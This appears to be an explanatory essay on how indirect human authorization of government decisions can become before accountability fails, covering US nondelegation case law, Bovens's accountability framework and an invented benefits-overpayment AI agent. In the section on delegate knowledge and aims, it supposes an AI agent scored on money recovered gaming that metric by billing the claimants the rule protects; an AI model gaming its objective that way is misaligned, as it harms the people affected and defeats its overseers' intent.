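# How indirect can human authorization of AI decisions be before accountability fails?

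## What does it mean for a person to authorize a decision indirectly?

Most government decisions are indirect. A legislature passes a statute that gives a power to an agency head, and officials whom neither has met use that power to make decisions about thousands of people. Public law, which governs how public authorities use their powers, has long had rules on when such a decision still counts as the decision of the person who holds the power, and on who must answer for it. Those rules were developed for human delegates. Agencies now also give work to AI systems, some of which pass parts of it on to other systems, so a person's last deliberate act may come several steps before the decision that a citizen receives.

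Delegation means giving another person, body or system the power to decide on one's behalf. When the delegate passes that power on, lawyers call it subdelegation. A chain of delegation is the series of grants that links a final decision to whoever first held the power. Authorization is the act by which someone entitled to decide makes a decision, or a class of decisions, their own. A person can authorize a decision without delegating the power to make it. For example, a minister who reads and signs an order that a clerk drafted has authorized it and kept the power to decide. If the minister lets the clerk sign instead, the minister has delegated that power and authorized a class of orders without knowing what they will contain.

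Being able to do something is also different from having the authority to do it. A program with access to a payment system can send money whether or not anyone gave it the right to. Bucci and Lu hold that software never has authority of its own and can only exercise authority that a person or organisation has granted. Their *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* is a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops digital identity specifications.

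Accountability exists when someone can make an identifiable person explain a decision, correct it and bear consequences for it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, an auditor or a court. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum may ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information is not enough, because no forum has to scrutinise it. Bovens accepts an organisation as the actor, which helps a court that cannot work out which official did what. But an agency can explain a decision only through its people and records, so if neither can show the reasons for the decision, the agency cannot explain it.

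### From the legislature to the courts

In an invented case, a statute requires a benefits agency to recover overpayments "where recovery is fair". The agency head issues a rule that staff should not recover an overpayment if the agency made the mistake and the claimant had no reason to notice, or if repayment would leave the household unable to pay its rent. A manager then deploys an AI agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools or other systems. The agent assigns one sub-agent to select cases and another to send demands. A claimant receives a demand for $1,900.

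In the United States, the federal version of this chain starts with Congress. Agencies have only the authority that Congress gives them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies*. They use it to write binding rules, grant or refuse benefits and licences, and bring enforcement cases. The statute may name the agency head, but often someone else decides. Nou (2017), in *Subdelegating Powers*, points out that lower-level officials and career staff with job protection exercise much of the power that agencies hold. For example, the Secretary of Health and Human Services passed the power to approve new medicines to the head of the Food and Drug Administration, who passed it to career officials there.

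Staff in turn rely on contractors and software. The federal government may use a private body's help only if that body works under an agency with authority and surveillance over it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces this rule to two Supreme Court cases about coal. A court or a parliamentary committee can question a contractor, but nobody can question a program in the same way, so someone has to answer for what it did.

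The courts are at the end of the chain. The U.S. Code (2017) entitles a person wronged by agency action to judicial review. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, judges can examine whether the agency stayed within its powers, gave adequate reasons and followed the required procedure, as the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) explains. The U.S. Code requires them to "hold unlawful and set aside" a decision that fails this review. If they also issue an injunction, it must specify, by name or title, the officer "personally responsible for compliance". The injunction therefore makes a particular person responsible however long the chain is, though that person may never have heard of the case.

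In parliamentary systems, Bovens writes, political accountability follows delegation. Voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers and ministers to civil servants, and each of these officials must answer to those who delegated to them. Courts are outside this chain because they gave none of these officials their power, and they hear only about the decisions that someone brings to them.

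### Three ways of being indirect

A person can be distant from a decision because others apply criteria that the person set, because more people handle the decision, or because the person approves a result without examining it. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) follows Dutch student grants over several decades, during which all three happened at different times.

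Originally, officials judged each student individually and their superiors signed off. The officials estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and decided that a girl needed less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The ministry was distant from these judgements because other people made them, but a student who got nothing could at least hope to find the official responsible.

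Computers arrived in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s the officials could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. The chain looked much the same on paper, and the officials were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice, Bovens and Zouridis write, they "merely pressed a button". This kind of approval is a rubber stamp, because the person giving it has not examined what they are approving.

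Then in 1986 a new Student Finance Act set out the assessment in great detail. Clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided and printed the letter, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. Because people now set the criteria and a machine applied them, nobody had to pretend to approve each grant any longer.

These kinds of distance call for different remedies. Clearer criteria help when the people or machines applying them misapply them. When a decision has passed through too many people, a record of who passed what to whom is more useful. Neither remedy does much about an official who approves decisions without looking at them. One kind of distance also doesn't imply another, since the last person in a chain of two may approve without review and someone in a chain of ten may read every file.

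Distance from individual cases can also have benefits. Closeness to a case once allowed a head of the grants department, who saw a student arrive by car, to conclude that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in comparable agencies which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when they were fully supported by expert systems, which are programs that apply rules to the facts of a case.

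When more people contribute to a decision, it is harder to establish who contributed what, which Bovens discusses as the "problem of many hands". Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements that let responsibility dissipate when AI systems are used in bureaucracies. They argue that these sinks result from choices in designing the technology and the institution, and are not an inevitable result of using AI. If so, the people who design the chain of authorization are among those accountable. The argument is conceptual and does not measure how often agencies choose well.

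### Approving a system and approving what it produces

In 1990 the Netherlands moved ordinary traffic offences out of criminal law and into an automated system. A camera photographed the number plate, police staff entered the data, and computers at a central collection agency issued the fine. According to Bovens and Zouridis, an official looked at the case only if the driver appealed. People had authorized the system but not each individual fine.

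For speeding, the difference is small. The fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour too fast was the same whatever the circumstances, so anyone who had read the table of fines knew how much each fine would be, provided the camera worked. But the manager in the overpayment case may have read the rule, tried the AI agent on two hundred old files and found the results sensible, and still have no idea whether it will bill a particular widow $1,900. It seems reasonable to think that approving a system counts as approving a given output only to the extent that the person could have foreseen that output, at least in outline.

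Someone has to decide how to get from the criteria to an output. Bovens and Zouridis argue that in the Dutch agencies, system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts did this. They chose the definitions, decided what vague terms meant and turned statutes into decision trees. They built their interpretation of the rules on students' travel expenses into the grant system's algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected that interpretation. A designer's misreading can affect everyone to whom the rule applies, while an official's misreading affects only the people whose files that official handles.

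In American courts, a plaintiff must challenge a particular agency action that causes harm and cannot ask a judge for wholesale improvement of a programme, according to the Congressional Research Service. Rules count as agency actions, so the plaintiff might challenge the agency head's rule as well as the demand. The manager's choice of AI agent and settings is harder to classify as an agency action. It may be the most important human decision in the case, but a court may consider it only when reviewing the letter that resulted.

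Bucci and Lu also distinguish systems that advise from systems that execute, and hold that advice influences a decision without exercising any authority. This distinction helps an engineer decide where to put controls, but it describes less well who decides. The Dutch computer of the early 1980s would count as having no authority, because it only made proposals. Bucci and Lu do recognise that components which filter or rank can shape outcomes without formally deciding them. The sub-agent that selects cases is an example, since it sends no demands itself but determines who can receive one.

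### What the delegate knows and what it pursues

Anyone who delegates faces two problems. The delegate usually knows more than the delegator, both about the subject and about its own conduct, and it may have different goals. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) calls these problems "information asymmetry" and "preference divergence", terms it borrows from the literature on how legislatures deal with expert agencies. Internal pressures or capture by an outside interest can pull an agency's aims away from its public purpose. Information asymmetry is harder to avoid, since Congress often creates an agency to supply expertise that Congress lacks.

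A difference in aims and a gap in knowledge do the most damage together. A delegate that knows more than the delegator but has the same aims is a good expert. If its aims differ but the delegator can see everything it does, the delegator can step in. If its aims differ and the delegator can't see what it does, the delegator may approve the wrong result in good faith.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) finds similar problems in AI agents. Users may not know before deployment whether a general-purpose agent can handle a specialised task, and they may be unable to tell afterwards whether it did the task well. Goals that are hard to express as a metric beforehand also tend to be hard to measure later. Fairness in debt collection is one such goal, whereas the amount collected is easy to count. If the manager judges the AI agent by the money it recovers, the agent could score well by sending demands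 to the people the agency head's rule protects.

This can happen even if the agent has no interests of its own. Instructions are always incomplete, and a system that pursues the measurable part of a goal can sacrifice the rest. In early 2025, Kolt described the evidence that AI agents pursue self-interest as limited but growing, and thought many of their failures came from incompetence instead. For example, an agent might demand $1,900 because it misread a rent record. The claimant gets the same letter whatever the cause, but incompetence needs a different remedy, because rewards and penalties don't help a system that can't read the record correctly.

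Both problems recur at every hand-over. Suppose each hand-over preserved the legislature's meaning in 95 cases out of 100, and failures were independent. After the four hand-overs between the legislature and a sub-agent, the meaning would survive in about 81 cases out of 100 (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). Real failures rarely fit these assumptions. A single bad setting can spoil thousands of cases at once, and a good check can catch a mistake made three steps earlier.

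### Where the questions arise in the overpayment case

The first problem is how much guidance the word "fair" gives. A legislature must give its delegate some guidance, which US courts call an intelligible principle, but how much is enough is debatable. A similar question arises when the manager turns the agency head's rule into instructions for software, because guidance that works for an official may not work for an AI system.

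The manager may also have had no right to hand the decision over, depending on whether a delegate may pass on its power and to whom. If the statute had provided that "the Director shall determine" whether recovery is fair, someone would have to decide whether the Director must do so personally.

A caseworker might also approve the demands in batches of 400. Courts have ruled on cases in which people signed what a machine produced, and some statutes on automated decisions specify what the human must do. We would learn more from experiments than from lawyers about how closely a person examines the 400th demand. The manager has a related difficulty in checking an AI agent that has gone through every file when the manager has not.

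When an AI agent delegates to sub-agents, the agency head's exception for households that cannot pay the rent must remain intact as it passes from the first agent to the one that sends the letters. Engineers have technical ways to limit what each agent along the way can do. More fundamentally, courts and legislatures made these rules for agencies staffed by people, and an AI system may be too different from an agency for the rules to apply.

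The claimant wants to know who decided it was fair to ask for $1,900. The agency head wrote a rule, the manager switched on a system, and the caseworker approved a batch. How indirect human authorization can be depends on whether any of them can explain the decision to her and change it if the reason is bad.

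## How much guidance must a delegator give?

The benefits statute in the invented case leaves the agency to decide when it is "fair" to recover an overpayment. In the United States, a claimant could object that Congress has handed its legislative power to the agency. Article I of the Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress, and the courts have long held that Congress may not delegate it, a rule called the nondelegation doctrine.

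Congress may still leave decisions to an agency if it supplies an intelligible principle. Writing for the Supreme Court majority in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), Justice Kagan restated that Congress must make clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority, and that courts and the public must be able to tell whether the agency has obeyed. Justice Scalia pointed out in 1989 that no statute can be entirely precise, so disputes about the test become disputes about how much precision is enough.

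### The cases from 1892 to 2019

In *Field v. Clark* (1892), importers challenged a tariff statute that let sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides enter the country free of duty. The President had to suspend the exemption for any country whose duties on American goods he deemed "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable", and the statute fixed the rates that would then apply. The Court upheld the statute, reasoning that Congress had made the law and the President only established whether the triggering event had happened. Deciding whether another country's tariffs are unreasonable takes more judgment than that description suggests, but Congress had at least settled what would follow.

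The Tariff Act of 1922 also let the President raise or lower duties by up to half, to "equalize" the cost of producing goods in the United States and in the main competing country. J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co., an importer, had to pay six cents a pound on a chemical for which Congress had set a duty of four. Chief Justice Taft upheld the increase for a unanimous Court in 1928. He wrote that Congress does not give away its legislative power if it lays down "an intelligible principle" that the delegate must follow. Production costs are hard to establish, but two officials who disagreed about them would at least be trying to calculate the same figure.

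The only two provisions that the Supreme Court has ever struck down under the nondelegation doctrine came from the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933. One let the President ban interstate shipments of oil pumped beyond state quotas. Although this power was narrow and clear, the Court found in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* (1935) that Congress had established no criterion and declared no policy for whether, when or how he should use it.

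The other provision let the President approve "codes of fair competition" for whole trades, and breaking a code was a crime. A federal court convicted the Schechter brothers, who sold poultry in Brooklyn, of violating the code for live poultry. The Supreme Court overturned the convictions in *A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935), partly because Congress had set no standards for what a code could contain. Congress had stated only general aims, such as rehabilitating and expanding the economy, even though the power covered trade and industry throughout the country.

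The Emergency Price Control Act of 1942 let an administrator set maximum prices that in his judgement were "generally fair and equitable", after giving due consideration to the prices of early October 1941. The word "fair" was no clearer than it had been in *Schechter*, but the Act tied it to a specific purpose, controlling wartime inflation, and to a set of past prices for comparison. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Court upheld the Act because the standards were definite enough for Congress, the courts and the public to tell whether the administrator had kept to them. Guidance therefore tells the delegate what to do and also lets other people show when the delegate has departed from it.

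The Court accepted looser phrases in the same period. It upheld powers to regulate broadcasting in the "public interest", to set "just and reasonable" rates, and to prevent corporate structures that "unfairly or inequitably" distribute voting power among security holders. The Court later explained that it had drawn the meaning of these phrases from each statute's purpose and other provisions.

*Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) concerned the Environmental Protection Agency's power to set air quality standards at levels "requisite to protect the public health". Justice Scalia took "requisite" to mean neither lower nor higher than necessary, and upheld the statute. He also wrote that Congress must give more guidance when it delegates wider power. Congress need give an agency little help in defining "country elevators", a type of grain store, but it must give substantial guidance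 on air standards that affect the entire national economy.

Scalia rejected the idea that an agency can rescue a statute that lacks standards by adopting sensible limits of its own. On his reasoning, the delegator has to supply the guidance, so the agency head's careful rule about rent and innocent mistakes could not save the benefits statute if "fair" were too little. The rule may still matter a great deal to claimants.

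In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), the doctrine came close to a revival. Congress had given the Attorney General "authority to specify the applicability" of a 2006 sex-offender registration law to people convicted before it passed. Taken literally, those words let one official decide whether the law covered these people. Justice Kagan, writing for four Justices, relied on the statute's purpose and history to conclude that the Attorney General had to register all of them as soon as feasible, which left him discretion only over practical matters. Justice Alito supplied the fifth vote to uphold the statute but was willing to reconsider the test, and three Justices dissented. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) recounts that signals from Alito and the dissenters led commentators to speculate that a stricter doctrine was coming.

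### What "sufficient" meant in *Consumers' Research*

The case that disappointed them concerned a charge on most American phone bills. Since 1996, telecommunications carriers have had to pay into a Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet services for people on low incomes, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural health care. Carriers may recover the cost from their customers, and most do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

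Congress set neither the rate nor a maximum. Every quarter a private company projects the fund's expenses and the carriers' revenues, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) divides the expenses by the revenues. Each carrier then pays that fraction of its own expected revenue. When the FCC proposed 25.2% for the first quarter of 2022, the non-profit Consumers' Research asked it to set the rate at 0% instead, and then went to court.

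The group argued that the contributions were taxes, and that a statute letting an agency raise taxes must contain a number, such as a rate or a cap. Six Justices disagreed. In the *Hampton* case and again in 1989, the Court had already refused to make a special rule for revenue. Such a rule would also have cast doubt on the Federal Reserve Board's funding, since the Board charges the Federal Reserve Banks whatever is "sufficient" to cover its estimated expenses. Justice Kagan added that a number need not restrain an agency. If Congress let the FCC collect any amount up to $5 trillion, the statute would pass the group's test but leave the agency free to do almost anything.

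Kagan therefore asked how much the FCC could raise under the actual statute, which requires contributions to be "sufficient" to support universal service. She held that this sets both a minimum and a maximum, rejecting Consumers' Research's argument that it sets only a minimum. If you asked a friend to order sufficient food for five people and 500 pizzas arrived, she wrote, you would not think he had followed instructions. The FCC may miss slightly in one quarter and correct for it in the next, but it breaks the law if it collects far more than its programmes cost. A court can check this by comparing the amount collected with the cost of the programmes.

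The word "sufficient" limits spending only if the cost of the programmes is limited too, because an agency free to invent any programme could always call a large sum "sufficient" to pay for it. Kagan found those limits in the rest of the statute. Congress had named the beneficiaries and said they should get services that are affordable, essential to education, public health or public safety, and already used by a substantial majority of residential customers. The challengers argued that the statute let the FCC redefine universal service at will, because it describes it as an "evolving level" of service. Kagan replied that Congress had let the services change with technology while keeping the criteria the same, since a programme that promised every home a landline would be obsolete by now.

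Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, counts this attention to context among four guardrails that the majority took from earlier cases. It may be the most useful of the four for anyone drafting instructions. The word "sufficient" alone would have set almost no limit, but it worked as one because other provisions specified who was to receive what.

### Justice Gorsuch's dissent

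Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, would like to replace the modern test, but argued that the statute failed even that test. He accepted the sliding scale and put taxation near the top. As far as he could tell, the Court had never let an agency tax people domestically unless Congress had set the rate, except possibly for some old property taxes where Congress capped the total instead.

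He also didn't think the criteria limited the FCC much. The agency had to weigh four factors and at least six principles, many of which involved competing goods, and he compared weighing them to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. He argued that mobile phones would meet the test of widespread use, so the agency could decide tomorrow to give one to every American.

Gorsuch noted that carriers paid the fund less than 4% of the relevant revenue in 1998 and nearly 37% in 2025, although Congress had not changed the statute. Shrinking revenue from the services subject to the charge, such as long-distance calls, could account for much of that increase even if spending did not grow. If expenses stayed at $2 billion a quarter while revenue fell from $20 billion to $8 billion, the rate would rise from 10% to 25%. Gorsuch acknowledged this effect but called it only part of the explanation,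 because spending had also risen from about $2.29 billion in 1998 to about $8.59 billion in 2024, nearly doubling after adjustment for inflation.

Kagan preferred to start in 1999 because some of the programmes had barely begun the year before. From then until 2024, the amount charged to carriers rose only from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion in constant dollars. Her baseline is fairer for judging how the FCC has behaved. But the FCC may have limited the increase by choice, so neither set of figures shows what the statute would have stopped it from doing.

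Gorsuch had better evidence in the FCC's own account of its powers. Since 1997 the agency had maintained that it must consider all four factors but need not find that a service meets each of them. In 2017 it set up a multibillion-dollar broadband programme that subsidised, among other things, high-speed services most households did not yet have. The majority now held that a service must meet all four, based on its own reading of the text and on what the government's lawyer had said at the hearing. Gorsuch accused his colleagues of rewriting the statute to save it. Whether or not that's fair, the majority upheld a stricter statute than the one the FCC thought it had been applying for over two decades.

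He also answered the $5 trillion example, with an argument more about accountability than guidance. If Congress did pass such an absurd cap, every member would have to explain to voters where he or she stood on a potential $5 trillion tax, and people would know whom to blame for their phone bills. More realistically, Congress would never pass it, because members would want to avoid those conversations.

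This is a good point, and Kagan's test doesn't really address it. A standard like "sufficient" can limit an agency while leaving voters unsure who chose the amount. If the legislature sets a number instead, voters can see its choice, but the number may do little to control the agency. Since a delegator can give adequate instructions and still be hard to hold responsible for the result, the adequacy of the instructions and the delegator's accountability need separate attention.

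The majority did not rule on two other provisions of the programme, which let the FCC support "additional" and "advanced" services for schools, libraries and health care providers. Gorsuch argued that the criteria the majority used to uphold the rest of the scheme don't apply to these provisions. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the case may not have settled the legal disputes over the fund.

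### Express authorization when the stakes are high

Courts can also ask whether Congress gave the agency the power it claims. Under the major questions doctrine, officials who claim a power of great economic or political significance must point to clear authorization, and a broad or ambiguous phrase is not enough. In 2022 the Supreme Court refused to treat a law about "safe and healthful working conditions" as permission for a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people. In 2023 it refused to let officials use a power to "waive or modify" the rules of student aid to cancel $430 billion of student debt. The wording could have been read to allow each policy, but a majority doubted that Congress would have granted so much power through such broad language.

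A statute that lacks an intelligible principle is unconstitutional under the nondelegation doctrine, but an agency that loses under the major questions doctrine can still get the power it claimed if Congress passes a clearer law.

The Supreme Court Justices disagreed about the doctrine in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026. President Trump had declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. He then imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which allows a President to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property in an emergency. Most imports faced a duty of at least 10%, and the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point.

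Six Justices held that the Act authorizes no tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts noted that 16 other words separate "regulate" from "importation", and that the government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. When Congress delegates power over tariffs, it uses words like "duty" and adds limits. One statute, for example, limits a surcharge to 15% and 150 days. In nearly half a century, no President had used the 1977 Act to impose a tariff.

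Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that relied on the major questions doctrine. Justice Kagan, with Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought an ordinary reading of the words in context was enough. But the doctrine has support beyond Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett. The dissenters, Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito, had applied it in earlier cases and objected to using it in this one.

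To show that the doctrine is old, Gorsuch cited cases on private agents and corporations. In an English case from 1827, the court held that an agent authorized to act generally in a man's affairs could not accept debts in his name. In another, from 1841, the manager of a mine could not borrow on the owner's credit, even in an emergency, because nobody had expressly authorized him to. An Alabama town with the power to license liquor sellers could not charge $1,000 for a licence, because a fee that high amounted to a ban. Gorsuch reasoned that people write broad instructions because they can't foresee everything, and that courts read them narrowly because a delegate can exploit loose wording against the interests of the person who wrote it.

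Justice Barrett accepted that this history supports a convention about how people understand instructions. But she objected to letting judges go further and reject a statute's most natural reading because they would prefer Congress to make the big decisions itself. She asked why judges should get in the way if the Constitution lets Congress grant a power. She and Gorsuch disagree about statutes that convey a major power without naming it. As Barrett understands him, Gorsuch would always require Congress to speak precisely, while she would let less obvious clues count.

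Gorsuch's argument is more persuasive when the delegator would struggle to take the power back. Congress needs a new law to end an emergency that the President has declared, and the President can veto it. A mistaken narrow reading is therefore easier to correct than a mistaken broad one, at least if Congress is willing to legislate. The argument is weaker for delegators who can change their instructions whenever they like, such as a mine owner who can withdraw the manager's authority.

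### Does the test have any force?

The Court has not struck down a statute under the nondelegation doctrine in ninety years, which is a poor record for a constitutional limit. The *Harvard Law Review* comment calls the doctrine "remarkably lax", and Gorsuch described the Court's enforcement of it as "feeble". Even Kagan, who applied the test in 2025, wrote that the Court has "almost always" found enough guidance. Since "public interest" has counted as an intelligible principle, a sceptic may fairly ask whether any phrase would fail the test.

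Cary Coglianese, in *Dimensions of Delegation* (2019), argues that the cases make more sense than this suggests, because courts consider other dimensions of a delegated power besides the clarity of its principle, such as the range of activity it covers. A vague principle may therefore be acceptable for a narrow power but not for a broad one. This fits *Schechter*, where power over the whole economy came with almost no guidance, and the sliding scale in *Whitman*. It also helps explain why "public interest" was enough for broadcasting licences, where the government had to allocate a limited number of frequencies. By Gorsuch's account, the Court found the same phrase inadequate in 1974 when the FCC wanted to use it to raise revenue.

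*Panama Refining* fits this view less well, since the President's power there covered only one product and one kind of shipment. Perhaps every power, however narrow, needs some guidance. A bigger problem is that the Court has found only two failures, both from the same statute and the same year. Almost any theory can fit two cases, so Coglianese's account may be right but still not help a legislator much in predicting a third.

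In *Nondelegation as Constitutional Symbolism* (2021), Kristin Hickman doubts that a stricter test would change much. The opinions of 2025 and 2026 give her some support. Gorsuch would still let Congress authorize officials to find facts and "fill up the details" of a policy, and judges would have to decide what counts as a detail, which is another question of degree. In *Consumers' Research*, he thought Congress could easily fix the problem by adding a rate or perhaps a cap. The FCC would then have kept running much the same programmes.

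Those who favour a stricter doctrine also disagree about where it applies. In the tariff case, Justice Thomas argued that the doctrine covers only rules under which people can lose life, liberty or property. He considered importing goods a privilege, so in his view Congress may delegate power over import duties freely. Gorsuch replied that the Court had never limited the doctrine this way and had examined a delegation over customs duties in *Hampton*. Kavanaugh has stressed that the doctrine has a more limited role in national security and foreign policy.

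Hickman's prediction is harder to reconcile with the majority's warning about the Federal Reserve and other financial regulators. Several of these agencies raise money without any limit in the statute, and a strict rule requiring a numerical limit could have forced Congress to rewrite those laws. Gorsuch thought the laws would survive because the agencies charge fees for a benefit or to cover a cost. The majority called that distinction a "morass", and it could easily have led to years of litigation.

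Counting the statutes that courts strike down probably understates the doctrine's effect. Legislators know the test and can write a principle into the bill. Judges can also supply limits by reading a statute narrowly, as Kagan did in *Gundy* and *Consumers' Research*. The *Harvard Law Review* comment, written before the tariff ruling, suggested that challengers might find five votes more easily by arguing about what a statute meant than by arguing that Congress had delegated too much. The challengers to the tariffs got six votes by arguing about the statute's meaning. Since 2024, courts have also stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, which leaves agencies less room to treat vague wording as permission.

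The Court could still strike down another statute, and *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine*, published by the Cato Institute, argues that none of the Court's precedents would prevent it. For now, the benefits statute would very likely survive. The Court accepted "fair and equitable" as a guide to setting prices across a wartime economy, and here "fair" governs only whether one agency should ask for its own money back. The claimant would do better to argue that the agency has misread the word, and that demanding $1,900 from someone who would then miss the rent isn't fair within the meaning of the statute. For that argument, she needs a court to give "fair" some definite meaning and needs to find out what the agency took it to mean in her case.

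## Can instructions to an AI system count as adequate guidance?

The AI agent that sends the demands also needs a definite meaning for "fair". Some administrative lawyers think this makes machines easier to instruct than officials. In machine learning, a program works out from past data how to make predictions. This requires an objective function, a formula that scores possible results so that the program can look for the best one. Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, argue that an intelligible principle is the same kind of goal as an objective function. Courts have accepted goals as loose as the "public interest", so a goal stated in exact, measurable terms should pass easily.

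Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, call such a goal a "highly intelligible principle" and expect it to survive even if the Supreme Court revives the nondelegation doctrine. They suggest automation could make agencies more accountable, because officials would have to state their aims precisely.

### What the formula settles

Suppose the manager in the overpayment case trains a system on old files. The system can make two kinds of mistake: it can demand money when recovery would be unfair, or leave someone alone when recovery would be fair. The manager tells it to minimise this cost:

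4 × (number of wrongful demands) + 1 × (number of missed overpayments)

For each file, the system estimates the probability *p* that a demand would be unfair. Sending the demand then has an expected loss of 4*p*, and not sending it has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. The system sends the demand whenever 4*p* is less than 1 − *p*, or equivalently when *p* is below 0.2. If the manager changes the 4 to 19, the cut-off falls to 0.05.

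Suppose 10,000 claimants each have a 10% chance of being someone the agency ought to leave alone. With a weight of 4, the agency sends demands to all of them, and about 1,000 of those demands are unfair. With a weight of 19, it sends none and gives up about 9,000 overpayments that it could fairly have recovered. Better data might sharpen the 10% estimate, but it can't determine whether the manager should use 4 or 19.

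The manager decided how sure staff must be that a demand is fair before they send it, or perhaps a contractor did by leaving a setting unchanged. Congress didn't set that threshold, and neither did the agency head, whose rule covers only when recovery is unfair. Unless someone changes it, a standard classifier treats an unfair demand and a missed fair one as equally bad, which here would mean billing everyone for whom a demand is more likely fair than not.

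This weakens the constitutional argument. Coglianese and Lehr mostly discuss cases where Congress expressly authorizes machine learning, and they expect Congress to set the goals too. But they think an agency head is more likely to adopt a system under an ordinary statute. The agency then writes the exact formula, and under *Whitman* an agency can't rescue a vague statute by adding limits of its own. The benefits statute therefore still depends on whether "fair" is enough guidance.

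The formula may help the claimant more than it helps the agency's constitutional lawyers. A caseworker also weighs one kind of mistake against the other, but usually without writing anything down. With the formula, an auditor or a journalist could find the manager's weight of 4 and object to it.

Coglianese and Lehr also compare machine learning to a thermometer that food safety officials use when deciding how to store fish. They cite a 2004 ruling that let the FCC rely on a private company's measurements of radio audiences, because the FCC still decided which station mergers served the public interest. The comparison suits the estimate of *p*, at least once someone has defined "unfair", but not the 4, which no instrument can measure. Coglianese and Lehr would presumably agree, since they insist that people must choose the goals.

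### When the formula measures the wrong thing

The system also needs old files that someone has labelled fair or unfair, and the easiest label to use is whether the claimant appealed and won. People who were too ill to appeal, or didn't know they could, would then count as fairly treated even if they paid the agency and couldn't pay their rent. The system would learn to bill more people like them and would still score very well.

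Small choices about units can matter as much. If the manager counted each missed overpayment in dollars and set the cost of any wrongful demand at $10,000, the system would accept a 16% risk of a wrongful demand to recover $1,900 but only a 2% risk to recover $200. Yet the larger demand is more likely to leave a household short of rent, so this formula would weaken the agency head's protection against unfairness where it matters most.

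Even a perfectly chosen formula would tolerate some unfair demands. With the weight of 4, the 1,000 wrongful demands are what the manager asked for, given the information available to the system. But the statute allows recovery only "where recovery is fair", and each claimant can argue that it wasn't fair in her case, so the agency can break the law even when the system follows its objective exactly.

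### Correlations that nobody chose

An objective function specifies a goal but leaves the system to find a way to reach it. In *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, Bell (2021) gives the example of a program that predicts which shoes people like from the fruit they buy for breakfast. The programmer didn't put that connection in and may be unable to explain it.

Bell compares this with how people write rules. In 1960 the Federal Aviation Administration barred airline pilots from flying after their 60th birthday, because the risk of a heart attack rises with age. The rule grounded many healthy pilots, but anyone could see why age was relevant. Bell doubts we would accept a law based on a trait with no intuitive link to the harm, even if it predicted the harm quite well. Courts also require some rational connection between the trait and the harm, and they hold agencies to a stricter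 standard than legislatures.

Suppose the benefits system detects that people who phone the agency on Mondays are seldom in hardship, and bills them more readily. Nobody from Congress down to the manager decided that Monday calls should count. The manager's formula allows the system to use them only because the manager didn't think to forbid it.

Requiring a delegator to approve every step of the reasoning would be too strict. In *Hampton*, Congress didn't tell the President how to estimate the cost of producing chemicals abroad. Bell also accepts that a system that weighs many factors should make fewer mistakes than a crude rule about age. I would draw the line according to what the correlation is used for, although the manager may not be able to tell. If Monday calls are only evidence of whether a household can pay its rent, the claimant can respond with her lease and bank statements. If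 those documents can't change the result, Monday calls have become a separate rule that nobody with authority adopted.

In 2018, France's constitutional court considered a similar complaint about a law that let public authorities make some individual decisions by algorithm alone. The challengers argued that self-learning algorithms could revise the rules they applied, so officials would not know the rules behind their own decisions and nobody could publish those rules in advance.

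The Conseil constitutionnel (2018) held that the government had not given up its rule-making power. The law only let an authority assess a person's situation by algorithm under rules and criteria that the authority had defined beforehand, and it permitted no departure from existing law. It follows that an algorithm can't decide cases alone under rules it has revised unless the authority has first checked and adopted the changes. The law also excluded algorithms that used sensitive data, and it required that people be told when an algorithm had been used and be able to appeal to the administration.

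This is more demanding than Coglianese and Lehr's argument, under which people need to set the goal but not the criteria for reaching it. It still leaves a difficult case, in which the manager trains a system once and then freezes it, so its rules never change but nobody can list them. Freezing criteria seems to me much less than defining them.

### Instructions in ordinary language

The agent in the overpayment case probably runs on a general-purpose language model, which the manager didn't train. Its developer trained it to predict text and then to give answers that people or other models rated highly. Those objectives were mathematically exact, as Coglianese and Lehr's argument requires, but they had nothing to do with overpayments. The manager steers the model with written instructions, which can be as vague as a statute that says to "recover the money where fair." Officials who used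 a chatbot to screen humanities grants, for instance, left the key term in their prompt undefined.

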